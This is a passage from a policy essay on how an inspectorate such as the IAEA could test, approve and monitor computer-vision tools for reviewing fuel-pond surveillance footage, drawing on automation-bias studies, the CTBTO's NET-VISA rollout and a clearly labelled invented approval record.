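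When the software fails, an inspector with the tool may do worse than one without it. For an inspectorate this matters more than the rise in overall accuracy, because a state that wants to hide a cask will try to move it under conditions in which the software fails. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, recommends bringing moderately good tools into safeguards early instead of waiting for small improvements. That makes sense if errors are accidental, but it is risky where someone may cause them on purpose. The paper's other recommendation, to set tools so that they miss less and raise more false alarms, is easier to accept.

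Matzen and colleagues had 587 people look for Ts with the help of a program. When the program was right 90% of the time and two thirds of its errors were false alarms, participants rejected 89% of the false alarms. When only a third of its errors were false alarms, they rejected 50%. In the first case, they also found more of the Ts the program missed, 44% against 26%, though that difference could be due to chance. Occasional false alarms seem to keep people checking, but Gastelum and colleagues warn that users may start to ignore the tool if there are too many.

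Averages also hid large differences between people. In one group of about 30, the program was right 90% of the time and all its errors were false alarms. Most participants rejected nearly all of the false alarms, but 11 accepted most or all of them. An inspectorate would not find a few inspectors like those 11 by looking at the average.

### Experts and cooling towers

Searching for letters on a grey background is very different from nuclear inspection, so the Sandia team also used photographs of real structures. Participants had to find the curved cooling towers typical of some power stations among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. Gastelum and colleagues compared online participants with a small number of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia, using a mock program that was right 80% of the time.

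The online participants did worse with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion, but the experts did not, and correct suggestions helped the experts. This is encouraging, since inspectors are experts too, but the expert group was small and a cooling tower is easy for a specialist to recognise. Gastelum and colleagues expect that inspectors facing unfamiliar equipment may behave more like novices.

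The results for the letters and the towers differed enough that *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (2022) recommends testing the effect of a tool's errors in the setting where people will use the tool. For the pond, that means testing IAEA inspectors as they review surveillance footage. No published experiment of that kind is known. Sandia National Laboratories' *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line* describes other tests in which Sandia employees stood in for inspectors. Tests with stand-ins are useful for choosing between screen designs, but the difference between experts and novices is a good reason not to approve a tool based on those tests.

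In one respect, the Sandia figures probably overstate how well inspectors would perform. Most of the pictures contained a T, whereas an inspector may go years without seeing a violation, and people are worse at finding rare targets.

### What hospitals have found

Medical researchers have run similar experiments on working professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI program suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

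Experience helped these radiologists but did not protect them, so the result for Sandia's experts looks less certain. However, the radiologists were rating suspicion, which is a matter of degree, and a reader in doubt may reasonably give weight to a second opinion. It is usually easier to tell whether a cask is hanging from a crane.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested how AI predictions affected nurses' assessments of patients. According to their own account in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. The researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases. The AI's most accurate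 predictions improved this separation by 53 to 67%, and its most misleading ones worsened it by 96 to 120%. A loss of 100% would mean that the ratings no longer separated the two groups at all. The nurses could easily handle many of these cases alone.

Hospital figures don't apply directly to safeguards. Patients don't try to deceive the software, and doctors often learn later whether they were right, while an inspector who misses a diversion may never find out. The mammogram experiment also included far more wrong suggestions than a good tool would make. The studies are better evidence that the problem exists among trained people than of how large it would be at a fuel pond.

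### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

Developers often propose to solve this by having the tool explain its answers. A camera tool might draw a box around the supposed cask, or produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer. A box helps the inspector reject a false alarm quickly by showing where to look. But it doesn't help with a missed cask, which is the more dangerous error, because the tool draws boxes only around casks it thinks it has found.

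Explanations may not stop people from following wrong answers either. In the nursing study, supplementing the AI's predictions with notes that highlighted the relevant vital signs made no significant difference. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a test in which people read X-rays before and after seeing a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Because people saw the heatmap and the decision together, the test doesn't show the effect of the heatmap alone.

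A confidence score has a different weakness, which is that it can lead people to accept a confident answer that is wrong. Matzen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed a program more readily when it reported high confidence. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* suggests that scores could help young pathologists who rely too much on AI, but adds that finding out how scores affect their training would take a long-term study. For the pond, the safest use of the score is probably to help choose which sequences inspectors review. In addition to the random sample, they could open the unflagged sequences that came closest to the alarm threshold, without seeing the scores.

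Warning people about a tool's errors helps less than one might hope. In chest X-ray reading, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Matzen and colleagues told some participants that the program might miss Ts, that this was its most serious kind of error, and that they should look out for it. These participants still found only 30 to 32% of the missed Ts. Others were told that their most important task was to correctly identify pictures with no T, whether or not the program was right. This group found 36 to 51%. Telling inspectors to confirm that footage is empty may therefore work better than telling them to beware of the software.

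### A test with and without the tool

In a joint test for the pond, the same inspectors should review the same footage with and without the tool. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that could serve as a model. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans both ways, at least four weeks apart so they would not remember the cases. In half the scans, the software had marked something that wasn't there. At the pond, half the inspectors should start with the tool and half without it. Otherwise, improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the tool. Reviewing a full 90 days by eye would take 36 hours at five seconds a picture, so testers would need shorter extracts.

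The testers also need to control the tool's mistakes. They can take a declared cask loading, remove the tool's mark, and omit the loading from the list of declarations the inspector receives. The inspector then sees what appears to be an undeclared loading that the tool missed. The testers can also create false alarms by adding marks to innocent scenes. This approach borrows Sandia's method of inventing the program's answers, and it produces enough errors to study even when the real tool rarely fails.

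AI Frontiers recommends reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. The pond report should therefore give at least four figures: how often inspectors accept correct marks, reject false ones, find unmarked casks, and find casks when working without the tool. It should also show how much these figures vary between inspectors. With 100 staged casks, a pair whose true joint rate is 85.5% would usually score between 79 and 92, so a difference of two or three points between two versions of the screen would be weak evidence that one is better.

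Inspectors should do part of the test at their own pace and part under the deadline they face in real work. In the Sandia experiments, participants who accepted a false alarm usually answered faster than those who rejected it. If inspectors under a deadline open marked sequences for only a second or two, some of the time saved with the tool may come from checking too quickly.

A good test result in the first week may not last. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports that people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers later became less able to spot even obvious errors. The testers should test the same inspectors again after they have used the tool for several months.

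### Planted events in routine work

People pay more attention when they know they are being tested. To measure how inspectors perform in their normal work, the inspectorate can plant test events in it. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. At the pond, a small team outside the review group could insert footage of an old cask loading into a working copy of the current footage, leaving the original, signed pictures untouched.

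If 25 inspectors each received one planted event a month, the inspectorate would have 300 results a year. One a day would give quicker answers, but inspectors would come to expect casks and look harder than usual, so the results would overstate how well they detect real ones. The inserted pictures also have to match the season, the lighting and the objects in the hall, or inspectors will learn to recognise signs of the insertion instead of the cask.

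The test should include some events that the tool doesn't look for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes how researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. About 83% didn't notice the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. An inspector checking for casks might similarly overlook a new opening in the hall's wall.

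The inspectorate must never present a planted event to the state as a real suspicion. The team that plants the events should keep a sealed list of them, and a designated official should check every suspected violation against that list before anyone contacts the operator. Inspectors should treat each alarm as real until that check is done. The testing programme is doing harm if inspectors start to assume that a strange picture is only a test.

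### Recording overrides

An override is an inspector's decision to reject the tool's answer. The record should contain the tool's version, the mark and its score, the inspector's decision, the time spent on the sequence and a short reason. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of bedside AI, recommends tracking overrides together with near misses and signs that staff have grown tired of alerts.

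Asking inspectors for their reasons is useful because they can reach the same decision by working carefully or by deferring to the tool. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes the reasons trainee radiologists gave for changing an assessment after they saw the AI's output. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An inspectorate could learn something similar by having inspectors judge some sequences before they see the tool's mark, then recording whether they change their minds.

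The number of overrides is hard to interpret on its own. Few overrides could mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it. Planted false marks help distinguish the two, because an inspector who accepts most of them is not checking. Many overrides may mean that the tool is poor or that an inspector is dismissing real casks. Wrongly dismissed marks cause most of the losses in the pond example, so a second inspector should look at every override before the sequence is closed.

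## Trial operation, approval and review after updates

A test with staged casks and chosen footage shows how the pond tool and the inspectors using it perform under observation. The inspectorate still has to try the tool in daily work, and a named official then has to decide whether inspectors may rely on it.

### How the IAEA approves equipment

The IAEA already uses a quality assurance procedure to authorise both equipment and software for routine inspection use, according to its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

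The IAEA first decides what its inspectors need and coordinates the member states' support programmes, through which governments help to develop it. According to an undated article in Nuclear Engineering International, apparently from the late 1990s, the agency had no research and development resources of its own. It could also buy existing products. Of two portable radiation analysers in the article, one came entirely from the German support programme and the other was an ordinary commercial product.

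The IAEA then tests whether the equipment it receives meets the specification, works reliably and survives transport, and above all whether inspectors can use it in a nuclear facility. Field tests follow. When the agency moved from analogue to digital cameras, it field-tested three systems, from France, Germany and the United States, before choosing any for routine use. A successful field test doesn't guarantee quick approval, as the floating robot for fuel ponds showed.

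Support programmes also contribute money and people. Five of them paid for much of the IAEA's 2025 workshop on AI, and Germany and Russia provided staff. This help creates a conflict of interest, because a government that pays for a tool may also be inspected with it.

Beyond this outline, no published document is known to list the individual steps, name the official who signs the authorisation, or state whether it expires. There is also no known public rule on how many violations an AI tool may miss. The IAEA may have detailed internal instructions on all of this, but a state would struggle to find out how the agency approved its camera software.

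### Running the tool beside the existing method

In a parallel trial, inspectors keep reviewing all the footage by eye, and only their results count. The tool processes the same footage, but the inspectors don't see its marks. Afterwards, someone compares the two sets of results.

Where the tool and the inspectors differ, a third inspector should look at the sequence without knowing whether the tool or a colleague picked it out. Neither the developers nor the manager who asked for the tool should settle disagreements. If the tool has found an undeclared cask that the inspectors overlooked, the IAEA has to follow it up like any other suspicion. This applies even before the tool is approved, because the pictures are valid evidence no matter how someone came to look at them.

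A comparison doesn't reveal what both methods missed. At the pond, the operator's declarations help, because they list loadings that both should have found. A document search has no such list, but reviewers can make an estimate. Suppose an analyst finds 40 relevant documents, the tool finds 60, and 30 are on both lists. The tool has found 30 of the analyst's 40, or 75%. If it finds 75% of all relevant documents, the total is

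40 × 60 / 30 = 80

Together, the two lists contain 70 different documents, so about ten are missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes the two searches are independent, but an obscure document is hard to find in either search.

How long the trial should last depends on what it is meant to test. If each pond has six declared loadings a year, a trial at one pond would need almost ten years to collect 59 loadings, whereas a trial at ten ponds would collect 60 in one year. Violations are too rare to wait for. If there were three undeclared movements a year across all 1,400 cameras, as in the earlier example, a trial with 20 cameras would have to run for about 70 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Testing whether the tool catches violations therefore requires staged and planted events.

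The trial is better at revealing false alarms, crashes and the amount of work the tool creates, so it should cover the busiest normal activity, which at a reactor is refuelling. Most power reactors refuel every 12 to 24 months, so a one-year trial at ten ponds would include several refuellings, while a trial of three quiet months at one pond would show very little.

### How the test-ban organisation tested NET-VISA

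The best real comparison comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is preparing the treaty's verification system. Its data centre in Vienna receives signals from sensors around the world. Software works out which signals came from the same earthquake or explosion, and analysts correct the resulting list of events. For many years the centre used Global Association, a program that had found every North Korean nuclear test since the first in 2006. Its proposed replacement, NET-VISA, calculates which set of events best explains the signals, using probabilities estimated mostly from events that analysts have already reviewed.

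NET-VISA grew out of a workshop with machine learning researchers in 2009. Staff later ran it on the stored data for all of 2013. In a smaller test, two analysts examined 177 events that NET-VISA had proposed from five days of data and that were not on the old program's list. They accepted 75 as real, and 33 of these met the standard for the centre's official bulletin.

In July 2017 the centre began running NET-VISA on current data alongside the old program. Only two analysts used it at first. From January 2018 all the analysts worked through the old program's list and then looked at NET-VISA's extra events. At this stage NET-VISA could only add events, so its mistakes took up analysts' time but didn't remove anything from the list.

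The table compares both programs' lists with the bulletin the analysts produced between July 2018 and July 2019.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the bulletin that the program found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| The program's events that were not in the bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA missed less than half as many of the bulletin's events as the old program. The second row is not a false-alarm rate, because some of the events left out are real earthquakes that too few stations recorded. The bulletin is also an imperfect standard, since the analysts had seen suggestions from both programs. Staff therefore made a separate comparison for 2013, using events that other evidence had located to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found more of these than either the old program or the analysts.

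In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared three periods of 1,200 days, two before the analysts began using NET-VISA and one after. The number of events the analysts confirmed rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day. A more active Earth is unlikely to explain the rise, because the old program's list became slightly shorter in the last period. Ali and colleagues, who work at the data centre, recommended replacing the old program with NET-VISA.

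None of these figures measures how well NET-VISA finds nuclear explosions. One concern was that it takes past earthquakes into account and so might overlook an explosion in a region where few have occurred. The 2013 data included a North Korean test, which received a total score of 821.5 after a deduction of 12.7 for its location. The largest deduction for any event that year was 23.8, so location hardly mattered for an explosion of that size. It could matter more for a small explosion that only a few stations detect. There is little real data to test this, because North Korea has carried out only six nuclear tests. Even if a program found all six, we could be 95% confident only that its detection rate was at least about 61%.

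Experts from the states took part in extensive tests on stored data, according to *machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (2019). Le Bras (2021) describes a dataset prepared for them that covers three months of 2016 and includes an announced nuclear test. *NDC testing of the NET-VISA application integrated with SeisComP3* (2021) explains how Australia's data centre checked whether its own copy of the program could reproduce the list from Vienna. The centre also added stations outside the treaty's network to see whether they improved the results in areas of interest to Australia.

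In *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) describe a later test of the complete processing sequence, in which a human analyst judged the results. The group includes CTBTO staff and people from Bayesian Logic, a company that works on the program, so this was not an independent review.

According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the states' technical committee, Working Group B, accepted NET-VISA's list as the starting point for the analysts in 2025. Its experts had reviewed six presentations on the plan. The approval came 16 years after the first workshop and more than seven years after all the analysts had begun using the program.

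An inspectorate could follow the same order with a camera tool. It would test the tool on stored data, then run it alongside the inspectors without showing them its results, then let it add to their results, and only then let it replace some of their work. But the last step is riskier for the pond tool, because CTBTO analysts confirm more than a hundred events a day and correct the software's list as they go, while the pond tool is useful only if inspectors stop looking at most of the footage.

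The NET-VISA trial also showed that a worldwide average can hide large regional differences. Between July 2018 and September 2019, NET-VISA listed 16% more events than the old program worldwide, but more than twice as many in the eastern Mediterranean. The most likely explanation was that it made more use of certain stations, including one on Crete. Reviewers of the pond tool should compare its results pond by pond and find out why one hall produces far more marks than the others.

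### Who should review the tool

The inspectors who will use the tool know the footage and can tell whether the screen is practical. But the tool would also spare them a lot of tedious work, so they are poor judges of whether it is safe to stop watching the footage. They should give evidence to the reviewers but not make the decision.

A separate unit inside the IAEA could see confidential pictures without their leaving the agency. The IAEA already tests equipment that others have developed, so this would be a modest change. But the unit might report to the same director as the people who want the tool, in which case it would need the right to put an unfavourable opinion in the file.

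States could also review the tool jointly, as they did with NET-VISA. This would make it harder for a state to complain later that the inspectorate had used a tool nobody else understood. But joint review takes time, and the reviewers might include experts from a state that is planning to cheat. An outside laboratory would avoid committee politics and could have more technical expertise. But most laboratories with nuclear experience belong to a government, so a laboratory might be assessing a tool that its own government's support programme paid for.

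For the IAEA, the best arrangement is probably a separate internal unit that makes the recommendation, helped by a few outside experts from countries that didn't develop the tool. The experts could work at the agency's headquarters, design some of the hidden test cases and write their own opinion. The Board of Governors would receive a summary. For a warhead classifier under a treaty between two states, both would have to approve the tool.

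### What to tell states about the tool's weaknesses

The CTBTO can be fairly open about its software because signatory states can obtain the same sensor data, and a state planning a secret explosion has little control over how the waves travel. Such a state probably cares more about the number and position of the stations than about the software. At a fuel pond, by contrast, the operator controls the lights, the crane and whatever hangs from it. A dishonest operator who saw a table of the conditions in which the tool fails could recreate them.

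Keeping everything secret would be a mistake too. A workable rule is to disclose a weakness once a procedure covers it. If the software is poor in dim light, the IAEA can tell the state that inspectors will personally review all footage from dim periods, so dimming the lights would attract attention. The IAEA can also announce that inspectors check a random sample of unmarked pictures, as long as it doesn't reveal which ones.

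Some weaknesses may be impossible to fix. The reviewers should keep those to themselves, but also ask whether the tool should be approved at all, since an operator may discover the weaknesses anyway.

All states could safely receive the intended-use statement, a description of the tests, the pass marks and the overall result. The host state should also learn which version of the tool the IAEA uses at its site and whom to contact with an objection. Outside experts who have seen the full results can confirm that the summary is fair.

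### What the approval record should contain

The record should allow someone who took no part in the review to check, years later, whether inspectors used the tool as approved. It begins with the permitted use, copied from the intended-use statement, and the tool's exact version.

The evidence should include bad results as well as good ones. If a developer submitted five versions and four failed, the record should mention all five. For each test, the record should give the date, the number of cases, and the person or unit that ran it. The limits are what the evidence doesn't cover, and the conditions are what inspectors must do about those gaps.

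A fallback is useful only if people have time to carry it out. Reviewing all 90 days of pictures from one pond takes 36 hours, so ten ponds would need 360 hours, which is most of one inspector's working time for the period. If the IAEA had reassigned its reviewers after adopting the tool, it might not have enough staff to do this. A lighter fallback would be to view one picture an hour from each camera, which takes six hours per pond. A loading that lasts two hours would still appear about twice on each camera. Inspectors should practise the fallback occasionally, since they may otherwise lose the skill.

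The approval also needs an expiry date. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA used one portable radiation analyser for about 15 years. This can be reasonable for an instrument that inspectors can check against a known source. A camera tool is used in a hall where the operator changes lamps, cranes and casks, so two years is a more sensible first period. If nobody renews the approval, inspectors should return to the fallback automatically. Otherwise a busy office could let an old approval continue for years by not discussing it.

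### Watching the tool after approval

The IAEA's workshop summary recommends quality controls on AI outputs throughout a system's life. At the ponds, inspectors can do this with almost no extra work by comparing the operators' declarations with the tool's marks, since every declared loading should have a mark. If the tool's detection rate fell to 80%, it would have a 96% chance of missing at least one of the 15 loadings that ten ponds declare in an average quarter. At a single pond, it would take more than two years to have a 95% chance of noticing the same decline. The IAEA should therefore combine the results from all ponds that use the same version.

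This check covers only ordinary loadings that the operator has declared. For other loadings, inspectors still need the random sample and the planted events. They should also track the number of false marks and "not reviewed" labels. A sudden drop in false marks could mean that the hall has been quiet, or that the camera has moved and no longer shows the crane.

The record should list in advance the events that suspend the approval, because people find it hard to give up a tool in the middle of a busy quarter. A single cask that the tool failed to mark is enough reason to stop relying on unmarked footage at that pond. The reviewers then have to find out whether the cause is local, such as a dirty lens, or affects every pond that uses the same version of the tool. If they can't tell within a few weeks, they should suspend the approval everywhere. Inspectors would review the footage recorded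 since the last check that showed the tool was working.

Withdrawal is permanent suspension. The IAEA should keep a withdrawn version and the computer it ran on for as long as a state could challenge any finding that relied on that version.

### Which changes reopen the review

The CTBTO has a useful rule for reviewing its monitoring stations after changes. It certifies a station once the station meets its technical requirements, a use of "certification" unrelated to a host protecting its secrets. It reviews the certification again, a process it calls revalidation, after a renovation or equipment change that significantly affects the station's response, detection capability, or the availability or quality of its data. Replacing a sensor may therefore require revalidation, while replacing a fence does not. In 2025 the CTBTO revalidated ten stations and one system for detecting radioactive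 gases.

Weapons lawyers have a similar debate about modified weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after the first review. Applying this to every software patch would require constant legal review. Under the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, developers run a regression test after a change and do more testing if the system can now operate in a new way. Systems that keep learning while in use are the hardest case, because there may be no single change that clearly calls for a new review.

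A regression test runs the new version on stored cases and compares its answers with the old version's. This is enough for a change that isn't supposed to alter any answers, such as a security patch. For the pond tool, every mark should stay the same. The stored cases should include many sequences close to the alarm threshold, where small differences in arithmetic are most likely to add or remove a mark. If any mark changes, the developer has to explain why, and the review reopens if the explanation isn't convincing.

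Retraining is meant to change a model's answers, so a regression test isn't enough to decide whether the new version is acceptable. A retrained model may pass all the stored test cases and still fail on a type of cask it used to recognise.

| Change at the pond | What the IAEA should do |
|---|---|
| Security patch or faster computer | Regression test |
| New screen layout | Regression test and a short test with inspectors |
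| New alarm threshold | Measure misses and false alarms again, then repeat the test with inspectors |
| Retraining, even with pictures from the same ponds | New accuracy tests with unseen cases, then a short parallel trial |
| New camera | Accuracy tests with its pictures and a check of the Subsidiary Arrangements |
| New type of cask or lighting, with no change to the tool | Review by eye until tests cover the new conditions |
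| New reactor type | Full review, starting with the intended-use statement |
| Supplier retires the model | Fallback, and a full review of the replacement |

NET-VISA shows how regular retraining can complicate approval. In the configuration the centre used around 2020, it recalculated many of its probabilities every week from the previous 60 days of reviewed events, so an approval would strictly have been out of date within a week. Staff had chosen 60 days after comparing several periods, giving a missed event ten times the weight of a spurious one. The version that states accepted in 2025 uses "long term priors", which presumably means probabilities based on a longer period, though the CTBTO's annual report doesn't explain the term.

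Weekly learning may be acceptable when analysts correct the results every day. It would be unwise at the pond, where a mistake in one update could affect footage that nobody watches. The IAEA should keep the approved model fixed and save improvements for an occasional new version. If it wants regular updates, it could approve the whole updating procedure, with a limit on how far the results may change and a hidden test before each new version is used.

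Outside suppliers can force a change at an inconvenient time. A language model that runs on a company's computers may become unavailable when the company replaces it. The IAEA could then no longer rerun an old case to answer a state's objection. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei report that the agency already uses commercial security tools with built-in AI to deal with cyberthreats and equipment tampering, so it depends on suppliers to some extent. For inspection work, it should keep its own copy of the model or have a contract that guarantees enough notice to review a replacement. If a supplier gives six months' notice and a review takes a year, inspectors will work without the tool for at least six months.

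### A completed record for the pond

The tool and the results in this record are invented. Inspectors using the tool found slightly more staged casks overall than without it, but fewer of the casks whose marks the testers had removed. The official therefore requires someone who can't see the tool's marks to view the random sample.

| Entry | Approval record |
|---|---|
| Tool | Pond classifier, version 1.0, with the fingerprint of every file it needs |
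| Permitted use | Marking picture sequences that may show a cask at ten named ponds of one design. The tool gives no opinion on compliance |
| Legal check | Complete for all ten ponds. IAEA staff trained the model inside the agency, and no company received pictures |
| Accuracy tests | The tool found 59 of 59 ordinary loadings, 59 of 59 in dim light (10 staged, 49 artificial) and 59 of 59 with covered or unfamiliar casks (8 staged, 51 artificial). It labelled all 59 unusable periods "not reviewed" |
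| Detection rate supported by real footage alone | At least 95% for ordinary loadings, 74% in dim light and 68% for covered or unfamiliar casks |
| Parallel trial | Twelve months at ten ponds, including seven refuellings. The tool marked all 60 declared loadings, and inspectors working by eye found 58. False marks averaged 19 per pond every 90 days, against a limit of 26 |
| Test with inspectors | With the tool, they found 86 of 100 staged casks, including 14 of the 25 whose marks the testers had removed. Without it, they found 84, including 20 of the same 25 |
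| Limits | No evidence for other pond designs or for loadings that take less than two hours. Little real evidence for covered casks |
| Conditions | Every 90 days, an inspector who can't see the marks views 412 random unmarked pictures from each pond. Inspectors review all footage from dim periods, and a second inspector checks every rejected mark |
| Fallback | Inspectors view one picture an hour from each camera, and all the footage if anything disagrees with the operator's declarations |
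| Suspension | At one pond after any cask without a mark. At all ten if the cause is unclear after three weeks, or if false marks average more than 26 in two successive periods |
| Reviewers | A separate IAEA unit and two outside experts from countries that didn't pay for the tool. One expert wanted more staged loadings in dim light before approval, and her opinion is in the file |
| Information for states | The ten host states have the intended-use statement, a summary of the tests, the version number and a contact for objections |
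| Decision | Approved from 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2029, unless a change reopens the review earlier. Signed by the responsible official, whose name is in the record |
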